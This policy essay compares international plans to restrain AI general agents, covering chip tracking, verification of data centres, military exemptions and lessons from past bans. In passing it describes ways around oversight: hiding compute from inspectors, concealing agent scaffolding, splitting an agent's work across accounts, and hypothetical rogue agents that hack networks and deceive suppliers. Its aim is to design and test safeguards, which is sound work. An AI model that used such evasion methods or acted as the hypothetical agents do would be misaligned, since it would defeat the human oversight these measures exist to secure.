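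The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing chips. According to Alexander, the project calculates that a state secretly using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort starting a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

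At the speed in the table, 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would pass MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 11 minutes. If they could all work together, they could repeat the estimated training run of Grok 4 in about four days. The decade in Plan A is the time a secret project would need to overtake everyone else, starting with about one-thirtieth of the computing power the leading companies had before the deal. A general agent can be dangerous long before that, so governments that used Plan A's checks to protect a world of services would have to calculate a new safe period for general agents. That period might be zero, since a state can download an open-weight model and skip the training.

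The same hidden chips would also be a problem for the MIRI agreement, because a state that can hide them from one treaty's inspectors can probably hide them from another's. A freeze makes the problem worse in one respect. Under Plan A, a secret project has to overtake lawful AI that keeps improving, while under a freeze it only has to pass a fixed level of capability. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might one day have to weigh the risk of a covert project against the risk of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

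Neither plan's defenders promise success. In the comments on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, a defender of the plan's modelling estimated a chance of around 10% that a covert project would surpass the top human experts undetected before 2040, and about 50% that the deal would dissolve or significantly degrade by then.

### Checking a data centre without learning its secrets

Both designs bring a rival's staff into some of a country's most valuable buildings. The MIRI draft forbids inspectors to take away data or storage devices, but an inspector who understands the code can memorise the main idea. Plan A reduces this problem by requiring companies to publish their research. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* favours such openness because people could learn which developments are frightening and stop pursuing them, but publication also gives every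 secret project the latest methods.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a check that reveals much less. Devices on every wire between a cluster and the outside world compute hashes of the data that passes. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes but doesn't disclose it. The auditor receives only the hashes, but can later pick some of them and require the owner to produce the matching data for a secure system to examine.

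*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* builds a larger design around this idea. The secure system would stay inside the monitored facility and report only what both sides had agreed to disclose, such as whether the work came from an approved model. The design adds monitors to existing hardware, and its author hopes they will cost less than 10% as much as the hardware, ideally less than 1%.

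Random checks can be sparse because a cheating state has to avoid detection every time. If auditors examine one record in a million, a state that uses a model in prohibited ways a million times has a 37% chance of escaping detection, and one that does so five million times has less than a 1% chance.

False alarms are harder to deal with. If the system examines a million records a day and wrongly flags one in 100,000, it produces ten false alarms a day. A state that treats them all as violations will soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all as faults gives a cheat an excuse. The overview cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning. It recommends that the parties agree beforehand on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that must end with a finding of either a fault or a deliberate act.

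A simpler method limits how fast data can move between groups of chips. With present methods, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that only run one. Experiments in MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* show that bandwidth limits can distinguish training from running a model, and inspectors need to know only how much data is moving. This helps enforce a ban on training, but a general agent that runs on a finished model would stay within the limit.

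Most of this equipment is not ready. Alexander says Plan A's version would take one or two years, and *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years with a serious effort. Scher and colleagues think secure controls built into the chips are two to five years away. Until then, they propose keeping inspectors on site or turning the chips off.

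Some critics say that tracking chips this closely would create a surveillance state. Alexander replies that the United States already regulates the makers and sellers of Xanax in much the same way, with registration, inspections and security rules, and few people call that a dystopia. He adds that hardly anyone noticed when, in January 2026, the Trump administration required bank-style identity checks on buyers of certain chips. This is a fair defence of rules for chip factories and data centres, but a weaker defence of the MIRI draft, which would let foreign officials question researchers about their work. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think a race to superintelligence carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology.

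### If the agreement breaks down

A state that wants to leave the MIRI agreement must give 12 months' notice and help the others ensure that it can't build superintelligence. A government leaving in order to build it would have little reason to cooperate. It would still have its chips, so its breakout time could be short. Scher and colleagues considered having states destroy their chips and chip factories, which might lengthen breakout time to a decade or more, but judged that the world would lose too many useful applications.

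Plan A would leave the world with far more chips when it failed. Tom Davidson, one of its critics, calls them "dry tinder" because the growing stock would be available for dangerous research as soon as the rules lapsed. The plan's supporters deliberately accept some of this risk. They prefer to make progress by adding chips while holding back new methods, because new methods spread to secret projects and chips don't.

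The proposed safeguard is cryptographic software on the chips that would eventually let either the United States or China halt them at any time. Cruder switches would be used until the software is ready. This could deter a breakout, but if the services that watch for rogue agents ran on the same chips, a government could shut down its rival's defences and research together, perhaps just as a rogue agent appeared. Those services would need separate hardware that neither government could halt this way, and inspectors would have to confirm that nobody used it for anything else.

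The two groups also disagree about how long any agreement can last. Alexander notes that the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for a few decades before the last one expired in 2026, and concludes that Plan A should be complete within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows how hard it is to make superintelligence safe, so governments should prepare for a long halt.

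China might not agree to either plan. Alexander reports that the AI Futures Project considers Chinese agreement plausible because China has similar worries about the speed and dangers of AI and, being behind, would gain from an enforced tie. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports the opposite view, that China will refuse any deal that keeps it in second place while the United States will insist on staying ahead. The essay acknowledges that terms acceptable to both would be hard to find, but says such deals often look impossible until events make them urgent.

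### Whether services could grow

Under the MIRI agreement, AI services could become more numerous but not much more capable. Companies could keep running old models, combine them in new ways and train narrow systems for particular jobs. But the service central to Drexler's model, which builds better services, would be largely illegal wherever it improved general AI. Defensive services would therefore stay close to the capability of the models that existed when the agreement began.

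That might be enough if attackers had to use the same old models. In the risk model with *N* actors, the freeze would stop a rogue agent's chance of beating the defence, *q*, from rising with every new release, and defenders could use the time to repair networks and stockpile medicines. Scher and colleagues would not rely on this. They argue that some weapons, perhaps biological ones, will always be cheaper to use than to defend against. Attackers may also have better tools for a while, even where defenders would eventually win.

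Under Plan A, the defence could improve until the mid-2030s. Its designers expect that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leading company's computing power, and AI from some companies and countries would watch the work of others. Drexler similarly suggested using diverse systems to check one another. A commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* doubts that any rules could control millions of systems as capable as the greatest human geniuses. To control them, the plan would keep them in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades.

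However, these systems would not be services in Drexler's sense. They would spend years on open-ended research, and around 2040 AI would get the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. The plan would then allow superintelligence. A government that wanted a permanent world of services would have to leave Plan A before that stage. This might be possible, since Rodriguez and Cox, who interviewed Kokotajlo, report that the pause can continue indefinitely if the safety problem remains unsolved.

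### A general agent made from permitted parts

The largest cluster that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered has 16 H100s. Each H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the cluster has 1.28 terabytes, enough for a model with a trillion parameters. Somebody could therefore buy an unregistered cluster, download one of the largest open-weight models in the world, add scaffolding and tell the system to make money indefinitely.

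The owner would probably break no rule. The draft's definition of the methods used to create frontier models leaves out prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's weights. Scher and colleagues say the research ban should cover better ways of running models, but this owner isn't doing research. They accept that governments can't stop people from using weights that are already public. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously seem dangerous enough for this to matter. They warned that once a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control use as well as training, with more invasive measures. The agreement will leave more capable models in circulation if governments take longer to sign it.

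Plan A has the same gap. It would end the training of new open-weight models after 2030 but include no effort to find old ones, so anyone who had kept a copy of a capable model released in 2029 could still use it.

An agent inside a declared data centre would be easier to catch. The system overview proposes that inspectors approve scaffolding as well as models and keep a list of prohibited uses. If the list included pursuing open-ended goals, a company that ran the whole agent on monitored chips would have to hide its scaffolding or get it approved under a false description.

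A customer who ran the scaffolding on a laptop could avoid this unless someone linked the agent's separate requests. But Plan A also calls for companies to retain no data from consumer AI. This protects users from being reported for what they type, but it also destroys the evidence of a standing goal. As a compromise, providers could delete the content of requests but record how long each account's software had run without a break. Inspectors could then question the owners of agents that never seemed to stop, although a careful builder would spread the work over many accounts.

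## Bringing in states that want autonomous weapons

Both plans need the United States and China to let a rival's inspectors into their data centres, and each country's armed forces are the most likely to refuse. An army may think that accepting a limit on AI means losing the next war, whereas a company that accepts one loses some profit. Armies also keep secrets by law, don't need customers, and serve the governments that write the rules. A holdout state is one that refuses to join a restriction or exempts itself from it, and a military exemption is the easiest kind for a government to defend at home.

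### What autonomy offers an army

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention, according to the UN guidance cited in Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The most immediate reason to want autonomous weapons is that they can withstand jamming. A remotely piloted drone usually needs a radio link, and an enemy who cuts the link in the last kilometre can save the target. Onboard software can finish the attack without the link. Suppose jammers stop 80 of every 100 piloted drones, while autonomous drones are unaffected by jamming but hit the wrong thing 40% of the time. From 100 drones of each kind, the army gets 20 hits with the piloted drones and 60 with the autonomous ones. It may well accept the 40 errors, even if some kill civilians.

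Machines also decide faster than people. A missile that flies at 1,000 metres a second and appears on radar 20 kilometres away leaves 20 seconds to respond. An officer who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can deal with only two missiles in that time, so an enemy can get one through by firing three at once. For this reason, warships have carried guns with an automatic mode since the 1980s.

Autonomous weapons also keep soldiers out of danger and let one person supervise many machines. A government that struggles to recruit may prefer them even if they fight a little worse than the soldiers they replace.

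Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that deployment of autonomous weapons, particularly drones, is growing in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars. This probably overstates how autonomous the weapons are, since people still pilot many of those drones. In *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), ABC News cites activists, who say more cautiously that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few places but not widely.

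### Why two cautious states might both build

Suppose two rival states, A and B, each decide whether to build a general agent for military use. The table gives each state's payoff, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's first.

| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by building no matter what B does, since it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. The same is true of B. Both therefore build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the security dilemma in its most severe form, and it can happen even if neither state wants a war.

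Verification changes the payoffs. Suppose inspectors catch a secret builder in time with probability *d*, and the other state then builds too, which leaves both with 2. Cheating on a rival who holds back is now worth 4 − 2*d* on average, which is less than 3 if *d* is above 50%. With *d* at 80%, the table becomes:

| | B restrains itself | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 2.4 |
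| **A builds** | 2.4, 1.8 | 2, 2 |

Each government now does best to hold back if the other does, but it still does best to build if the other builds. A will hold back only if it thinks the chance that B will do so is greater than (1 − *d*)/*d*, where *d* is the share of cheats that inspectors catch. That threshold is 25% here, where inspectors catch 80% of cheats, and would be 67% if they caught only 60%. The two governments therefore need less trust in each other when inspection is better.

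The states are mutually vulnerable because a rogue agent would not stay within one state's borders. Suppose that every agent either state builds lowers each state's expected payoff by *c*. In the first table, if *c* is above 1, each state does better to hold back whatever the other does, and inspectors are unnecessary. But if *c* is 0.8, both still build, and each ends up with 0.4 instead of the 2 it would get without the shared danger. A moderate shared danger thus makes the race more harmful without stopping it, but it also makes inspection more effective. When *c* is 0.5, cheating stops being worthwhile once *d* passes 20%, compared with 50% without the shared danger.

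But each government estimates *c* for itself, and one that trusts its own engineers will put it near zero. Nuclear weapons create a second kind of mutual vulnerability, because winning the race is worth less than 4 if the loser can still retaliate. An agent that could find missile submarines or disrupt launch orders would restore the temptation to race.

### Where governments stood in late 2026

Most governments say they want rules on autonomous weapons. Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the UN General Assembly's December 2024 resolution on these weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024). Fifteen states abstained, including China, India, Israel and Ukraine. The next year's resolution passed by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows. In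 2026, 163 states voted in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The more important change was in the US position. In November 2025, a UN committee voted 166 to 5 for a broader resolution on military AI (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The United States, which had supported a similar text in 2024, voted against it, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", although the resolution mainly urged states to keep discussing the subject and arranged a three-day meeting. An agreement strict enough to stop rogue agents would be much closer to the regime the US described.

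States do the detailed work on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. The convention's group of experts met for 30 days over three years and adopted a report on 4 September 2026, according to its chair's remarks in a transcript of preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons, a requirement for control and human judgement, and measures on risk and accountability. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the agreed definition a first step toward talks on a possible treaty.

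The omissions from the experts' report are more relevant to general agents. Austria complained that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed several missing elements, including limits on a weapon's ability to modify its own mission parameters. Such limits would have come closer than anything in the report to restricting systems that choose their own goals. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions and saw "big advantages" in the weapons.

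Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then asked the review conference to open negotiations on a binding treaty, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to one. Jurist reports that on 21 November the parties instead agreed to have the experts "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and put off deciding whether it would be binding. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

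When decisions require consensus, a proposal is likely to be blocked. If each of 128 states independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that at least one would object would be 72%. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one in another forum and adopt it by majority, as others did with landmines, but the states most likely to build the weapons could stay out.

Even voluntary promises are losing support. At the February 2026 summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of 85 countries endorsed 20 principles, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The principles were mild. For example, they affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged states to share information on oversight "where consistent with national security". The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration*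 (2026) now lists 45 countries, but not the United States, China, Russia, India or Israel. More than 60 countries endorsed the 2024 summit's document, and RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, notes that the 2026 text was the first from REAIM that neither the United States nor China supported.

Demand for weapons explains only part of the low count. Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*, reports that tension between the United States and Europe made some governments hesitate to sign anything. Ukraine endorsed the principles even though it has more use for autonomous drones than almost any other country.

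American policy gives the Pentagon wide discretion over autonomous weapons. A 2023 directive required commanders and operators to be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but did not require a person to approve each attack. In Geneva in 2026, the American delegation praised the experts' text on human judgement and favoured voluntary norms over a treaty.

China sounds more willing, but its definition is very narrow. In a 2022 working paper for the expert group, it called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, runs without human control from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. Few generals would want such a weapon, so banning it would restrict very little. But a machine that nobody can stop and that extends its own abilities is close to a rogue agent, so Beijing might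 find a ban on general agents easier to discuss than a ban on drones.

### Defence exemptions and the Anthropic dispute

Civilian AI law doesn't cover military systems. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever runs them. Under the act, a company that also sells such a system to hospitals still has duties toward the hospitals, but a defence ministry that builds a general agent for its own use has none. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI also excludes national defence, because the Council's 1949 statute puts defence outside its work, and it lets governments exempt activities that protect national security.

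Anthropic tried to fill part of this gap by contract. It refused to let the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the Pentagon had said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". He wrote that officials had threatened to remove Anthropic from their systems and label it a supply chain risk, a designation the government had reserved for adversaries. A Pentagon spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that work without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The dispute put a $200 million contract at risk.

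On 4 March, Anthropic received a letter from the Pentagon confirming the designation. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the designation covered only the direct use of Claude in Pentagon contracts and that Anthropic would challenge it in court.

The Pentagon had a reasonable point, since an elected government should not need a supplier's permission to do something legal. But "any lawful use" restricts an army only as much as the law does, and no treaty or civilian statute restricts military general agents in particular. A company's refusal is also a weak substitute for law, because the customer can go to a competitor. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons partly because they are still unreliable, and he had offered to help improve them, so Anthropic might drop the limit once they work better. Neither of Anthropic's two exceptions would have covered a general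 agent that plans a campaign or breaks into a foreign network.

### What an army could give up

A narrow autonomous weapon differs from a general agent, although diplomats and campaigners worry about both as military AI. A drone that searches one valley for tanks until its battery dies performs a bounded task. In Drexler's terms, it provides a service. A general agent might be instructed to keep the enemy's air defences out of action for as long as the war lasts. To do this, it could hack radar stations, rent servers, deceive suppliers and design new weapons, and the instruction doesn't specify how much is enough.

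A complete ban on killer robots could leave military general agents legal, because an agent that only breaks into computers is not a lethal weapon, and a ban on general agents could let states keep every drone in service.

Armies would probably lose less by giving up general agents than the deadlock in Geneva suggests. An army that wants to beat jamming, react in seconds or spare its soldiers can do so with narrow weapons. Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic tasks, which he draws when discussing human control, applies well to armies. A missile defence has seconds to act, but little is lost by waiting for a person to approve a campaign plan, just as with a company's strategy.

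Hacking is harder to divide this way. An attacker inside an isolated network can't receive instructions, just as a jammed drone can't. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, worked without instructions because its task was narrow. It looked for particular industrial controllers, attacked those and was programmed to stop spreading after a date in 2012. It still reached around 100,000 computers, but left most of them unharmed because they didn't control centrifuges. A general agent could find a use for nearly any computer it reached. Military hackers might still want one, because attacking a target they know little about takes broad skills and improvisation.

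Commanders could also assemble a general agent from permitted parts by connecting the drones to a planning service and a supply system, then giving the whole network a standing order to hold the front. A drone is easy to call narrow if its computer can only steer, recognise tanks and detonate, but it is hard to say the same of software that can give orders to every other system.

### Defensive systems and their parts

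*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), by the political scientist Robert Jervis, gives the classic reason to want the defensive systems that Drexler hopes for. If defensive weapons look different from offensive ones, a state can arm itself without threatening anybody, and a neighbour can tell what it intends. In the payoff table, a defence that reliably protected a state from its rival's agent would raise the payoff for holding back alone from 1 to perhaps 2.5. A state whose rival built an agent would then no longer do best by building one too.

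Defence is hard to separate from offence because the two share components. A program that finds weaknesses in a state's own networks can also find them in a rival's. Interceptors and offensive missiles both need target recognition and guidance. A blue team of AI services that designs protection against a new pathogen has to understand the pathogen. A rival observing such a system from outside sees most of what an attack would require.

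Drexler's idea can still work if designers restrict the system as a whole rather than its parts. An interceptor bolted to the ground with a range of five kilometres cannot be used for an invasion. A state could run its software for finding weaknesses only on computers whose owners have asked for it, and send the results straight to the people who repair them. Interceptors are easier to verify than software because a neighbour can measure their range, whereas an operator can copy software to an unrestricted computer in minutes. A rival would have to keep inspecting where the software runs, which requires access to the same military computers that were the original point of dispute.

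Defences can also encourage aggression, because a state that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to attack with its ordinary weapons. Both sides would therefore have to deploy defences at about the same pace.

### Three possible agreements

The strictest agreement would ban general agents for everyone, including armed forces. If even one rogue agent could defeat every defence, nothing weaker would be enough. The ban would also be the simplest rule to state, since an inspector who found a military general agent would not have to ask what it was for. But it would need the support of governments that would not even commit to a binding text on drones. Many states might sign without the largest military powers, or a state might sign and secretly carry on, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. Outsiders might notice secret work if AI researchers stopped publishing after joining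 military laboratories, or if a defence ministry kept buying chips it could not account for.

A carve-out with inspection would let armies keep narrow autonomous weapons if they opened their computers to checks for general agents. Armies would keep the weapons they have the best reasons to want, without a permanent privilege like the one nuclear states have. This is probably the most promising of the three options, if inspectors can do their work without learning how to attack the systems they inspect. The fingerprinting devices that some engineers propose for data centres might help, though they would be much harder to install on military networks.

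This arrangement would most likely fail because the military exemption grew. Plan A already assumes that inspectors will miss 1.5% of existing chips, so an exemption that covered more than that would be the bigger gap. If exempt chips began at 1% of the total and their share doubled every year, it would reach 16% in four years. The parties should therefore publish the share and agree on a maximum. A rising share, or repeated refusals to admit inspectors, would be a sign that armies were using the exemption to hide general agents.

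The most modest agreement would restrict only command functions, chiefly the decision to use nuclear weapons. In a 2025 resolution, the General Assembly demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists France, Israel and Russia among the opponents. The United States had also voted against it in committee, as Klare reports. Yet in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi had jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so states may find the principle easier to accept than the resolution.

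Such a limit would block one route to catastrophe but leave armies free to build general agents for everything else. It could also fail even if every government obeyed its wording, because the officer in charge might approve whatever the machine recommended. If an officer has approved 1,000 recommendations in a row, the machine may be excellent or the officer may have stopped reading them. Armies could find out by planting bad recommendations in exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If officers rejected all of 20, armies could be 95% confident only that officers miss fewer than about 14%, so the exercises would have to be frequent. An earlier warning would be officers taking less and less time to approve recommendations that were growing more complicated.

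## Enforcing a ban on something profitable

Armies may be the hardest to bring into a ban on general agents, but there are few of them. Governments would also have to stop companies and individuals from breaking the ban for profit. They have tried to suppress other profitable or useful things for more than two centuries, and some of those bans worked much better than others.

### The slave trade and the flags that protected it

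Britain outlawed its own slave trade in 1807, when its ships carried about half of the slaves crossing the Atlantic, and then spent sixty years trying to end everyone else's. The political scientists Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action*, put the cost to Britain at 1.78% of national income a year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons also died, mainly of disease. (The items in their table add up to 1.95%. The difference equals their figure for lost exports to West Africa, so the total may leave those out.)

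The navy, the diplomats and the courts account for only 0.05% of national income, less than 3% of the total cost. Nearly all the rest is business that Britain gave up or lost to competitors, along with higher sugar prices. A government planning a ban on general agents should therefore worry less about inspectors' salaries than about what its economy would give up.

For decades the ban mostly failed. Other states agreed in principle to end the slave trade but would not let British warships search their ships, so slavers sailed under whichever flag still protected them, often the American one. Traders shipped an average of 525,000 people per decade across the Atlantic between 1811 and 1850. According to The Conversation's *Royal Navy sailors were appalled by conditions on slave ships*, the Royal Navy released nearly 200,000 people, about 6% of the 3.2 million traders took from West Africa between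 1808 and 1863.

Britain even made the trade more profitable. In 1846 it stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than sugar from its own colonies, so planters in Brazil and Cuba produced far more and bought more slaves. In June 1850, British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and that September Brazil gave in and passed a law against the trade. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises research by the economic historians Gwee and Tan, who find that the patrols were at best modestly successful and that Brazil's law had the big impact. Cuba, the last large market, banned imports in 1867.

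In *Slave Trade on Trial*, the legal scholar Jenny Martinez calls international treaties, enforced by courts, a linchpin of the effort to end the slave trade. The treaties gave Britain a legal basis for seizing ships, but slavers could escape them as long as one country's flag still protected their ships from seizure. The trade collapsed only when the governments of the buying countries closed their markets.

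### CFCs and the price of the replacement

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), cheap gases that destroy the ozone layer and were used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, credits several features of the treaty for its success. It required permanent cuts from both rich and poor countries, compensated poor countries for the cost, and threatened to cut off trade in these chemicals with any country that stayed out. Barrett also acknowledges some luck, since replacing CFCs was fairly cheap and the companies that made them were the best placed to sell the replacements.

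By the start of 2010, countries were reporting that CFC production had ended. A few years later, scientists noticed that CFC-11, a gas used to make foam, was disappearing from the air more slowly than expected. NOAA's *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature* (2021) estimates that global emissions rose from about 56,000 tonnes a year in 2008–2012 to 70,000 in 2014–2018, give or take 10,000 for each figure. Emissions from eastern China roughly doubled, from 7,200 tonnes to 15,000.

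In July 2018, the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had confirmed using CFC-11. Traders told EIA that the chemical was better and cheaper than the legal alternatives. According to Global Insulation, one company said the usual replacement cost $150 more per tonne. Global Insulation also cited EIA's estimate that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized firms could have switched to CFC-11 after that replacement became scarce.

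China disputed the evidence (Caixin Global, *China Continues to Dispute Mounting CFC Pollution Evidence*, 2019) but also cracked down. By 2019 global emissions were back to about 52,000 tonnes. Park, Prinn and Rigby, in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (2021), conclude that the world avoided a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery, perhaps because scientists reported the problem in time and Chinese industry and government acted on it.

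### Narcotics

Three UN conventions, from 1961, 1971 and 1988, commit nearly every state to allowing narcotics only for medical and scientific uses. Even so, the UN's drugs office estimates that 316 million people used illegal drugs in 2023, about 6% of the world's population aged 15 to 64. Police can make drugs scarcer, but scarcity raises the price, which attracts new suppliers.

Production also moves to other countries. The UN estimates that between 1995 and 1998 the area planted with coca fell by more than half in Peru and doubled in Colombia. After the Taliban banned opium poppies in 2022, cultivation in Afghanistan fell by about 95% in a year, which shows that a government that controls the land can enforce even a very unpopular ban. Myanmar then became the world's largest opium producer.

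### Germs, gases and edited embryos

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped write it, signed it and then greatly expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president acknowledged the programme in 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

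The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). By July 2023 they had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that members had declared. They had less success with undeclared weapons. Syria joined in 2013 and handed over about 1,300 tonnes, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had used sarin again in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection.

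Gene editing of human embryos is a test case for a ban that rests on professional norms. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Chinese guidelines prohibited this but carried no criminal penalty. The girls' father had HIV, and fertility clinics already had a safe way to prevent him from passing it on, so the experiment met no medical need. A court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. No one is known to have repeated the experiment, although by 2025 American start-ups were raising money to research embryo editing.

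### What the comparison supports

The table sets general agents beside the six cases.

| Case | Gain from cheating | Substitutes | Producers | Visibility | Inspection | Penalties | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade | Large | Free labour, at higher cost | Many shippers, few big markets | Ships visible, ownership disguised | Naval searches where treaties allowed | Loss of ship, transportation, force | Ended after 60 years |
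| CFCs | Small | Good | Few large firms, later some hidden plants | Gas measurable in the air | Reports and air monitoring | Threat of trade ban, national penalties | Largely successful, one large known breach |
| Narcotics | Very large | Poor for most users | Very many | Crops visible, laboratories hidden | National police | Prison, sometimes death | Widespread use |
| Biological weapons | Uncertain | Other weapons | Few states | Very low | None | None automatic | Large programme hidden for 17 years |
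| Chemical weapons | Modest for most armies | Other weapons | Few states, many chemical plants | Moderate | Routine visits | Suspension, sanctions | Declared stocks destroyed, some use |
| Germline editing | Mainly fame | Other fertility treatment | Any skilled clinic | Low | Ethics committees | Prison in China | One known experimenter |
| General agents | Small for most builders, large for a few | AI services | Few can train, many can adapt | Low after training | None yet | None specific | Not yet known |

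Changes within a single case are the best evidence of causes, because much else stays the same. CFC-11 came back when its legal replacement became scarce and expensive, and the slave trade grew when sugar became more profitable. Both changes suggest that the gain from cheating matters a great deal, though lax enforcement also contributed to the CFC-11 revival. Slavers changed flags and coca moved to Colombia, which suggests that participation matters too, because business moves from countries that enforce a ban to countries that don't.

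The cases provide less evidence about inspection. The chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and a better record than the biological weapons treaty, but governments agreed to it after the Cold War, when they had less reason to cheat, and Syria cheated anyway. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on more than 50 years of nuclear inspections. Baker writes that good verification seems necessary for enforceable AI treaties but is only one factor in deciding whether to pursue them.

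With six cases and six possible causes, several explanations fit equally well. CFCs had good substitutes and few large producers, and scientists could measure them from anywhere, so we can't tell from the treaty's success which of these mattered most. Governments also tend to sign treaties about things they can do without. Hidden violations distort the record too, since anyone who scored the biological weapons treaty in 1978 would probably have called it a success.

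People may also forget cases of restraint because, as Matthijs Maas points out in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), they remember dangerous new weapons better than technologies that were never built. For example, states undertook or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most came to nothing. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though many need further study to establish why people held back.

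This history gives some support to Grace's argument in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that not building a dangerous machine at least deserves consideration alongside racing to build a safer one first. But Maas warns that AI lacks several features that made past restraint easier. Some of the technologies people gave up needed long development with no profitable products along the way, whereas AI companies can sell each improvement as they make it.

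### Whether services are a close enough substitute

A ban on general agents has one large advantage over a ban on narcotics, because honest users have a good alternative. AI services could replace agents as other chemicals replaced CFCs. How well this works depends on how much more a builder could earn with an agent than with services.

Suppose a violator gains *g* a year by cheating, inspectors catch a share *d* of violators each year, and the penalty is *F*. Cheating stops paying when *dF* is greater than *g*. A foam maker that uses 100 tonnes of CFC-11 a year and saves $150 a tonne gains $15,000 a year. If inspectors catch one cheat in 20 each year, a fine of just over $300,000 is enough to deter it.

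Ordinary penalties are sufficient when AI services are a close substitute for a general agent. Suppose a trading firm earns $10 million a year with AI services and would earn $10.5 million with a general agent. At the same rate of detection, the fine has to exceed $10 million, which the firm might be able to pay. If the agent would double the firm's profit, the fine has to exceed $200 million, and a firm that cannot pay that much has less reason to fear the fine.

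The gap is probably small for most buyers and largest in trading and AI research. A substitute does even less to deter people who want the forbidden thing itself. He Jiankui, for example, edited embryos even though he had a safe alternative for his patients.

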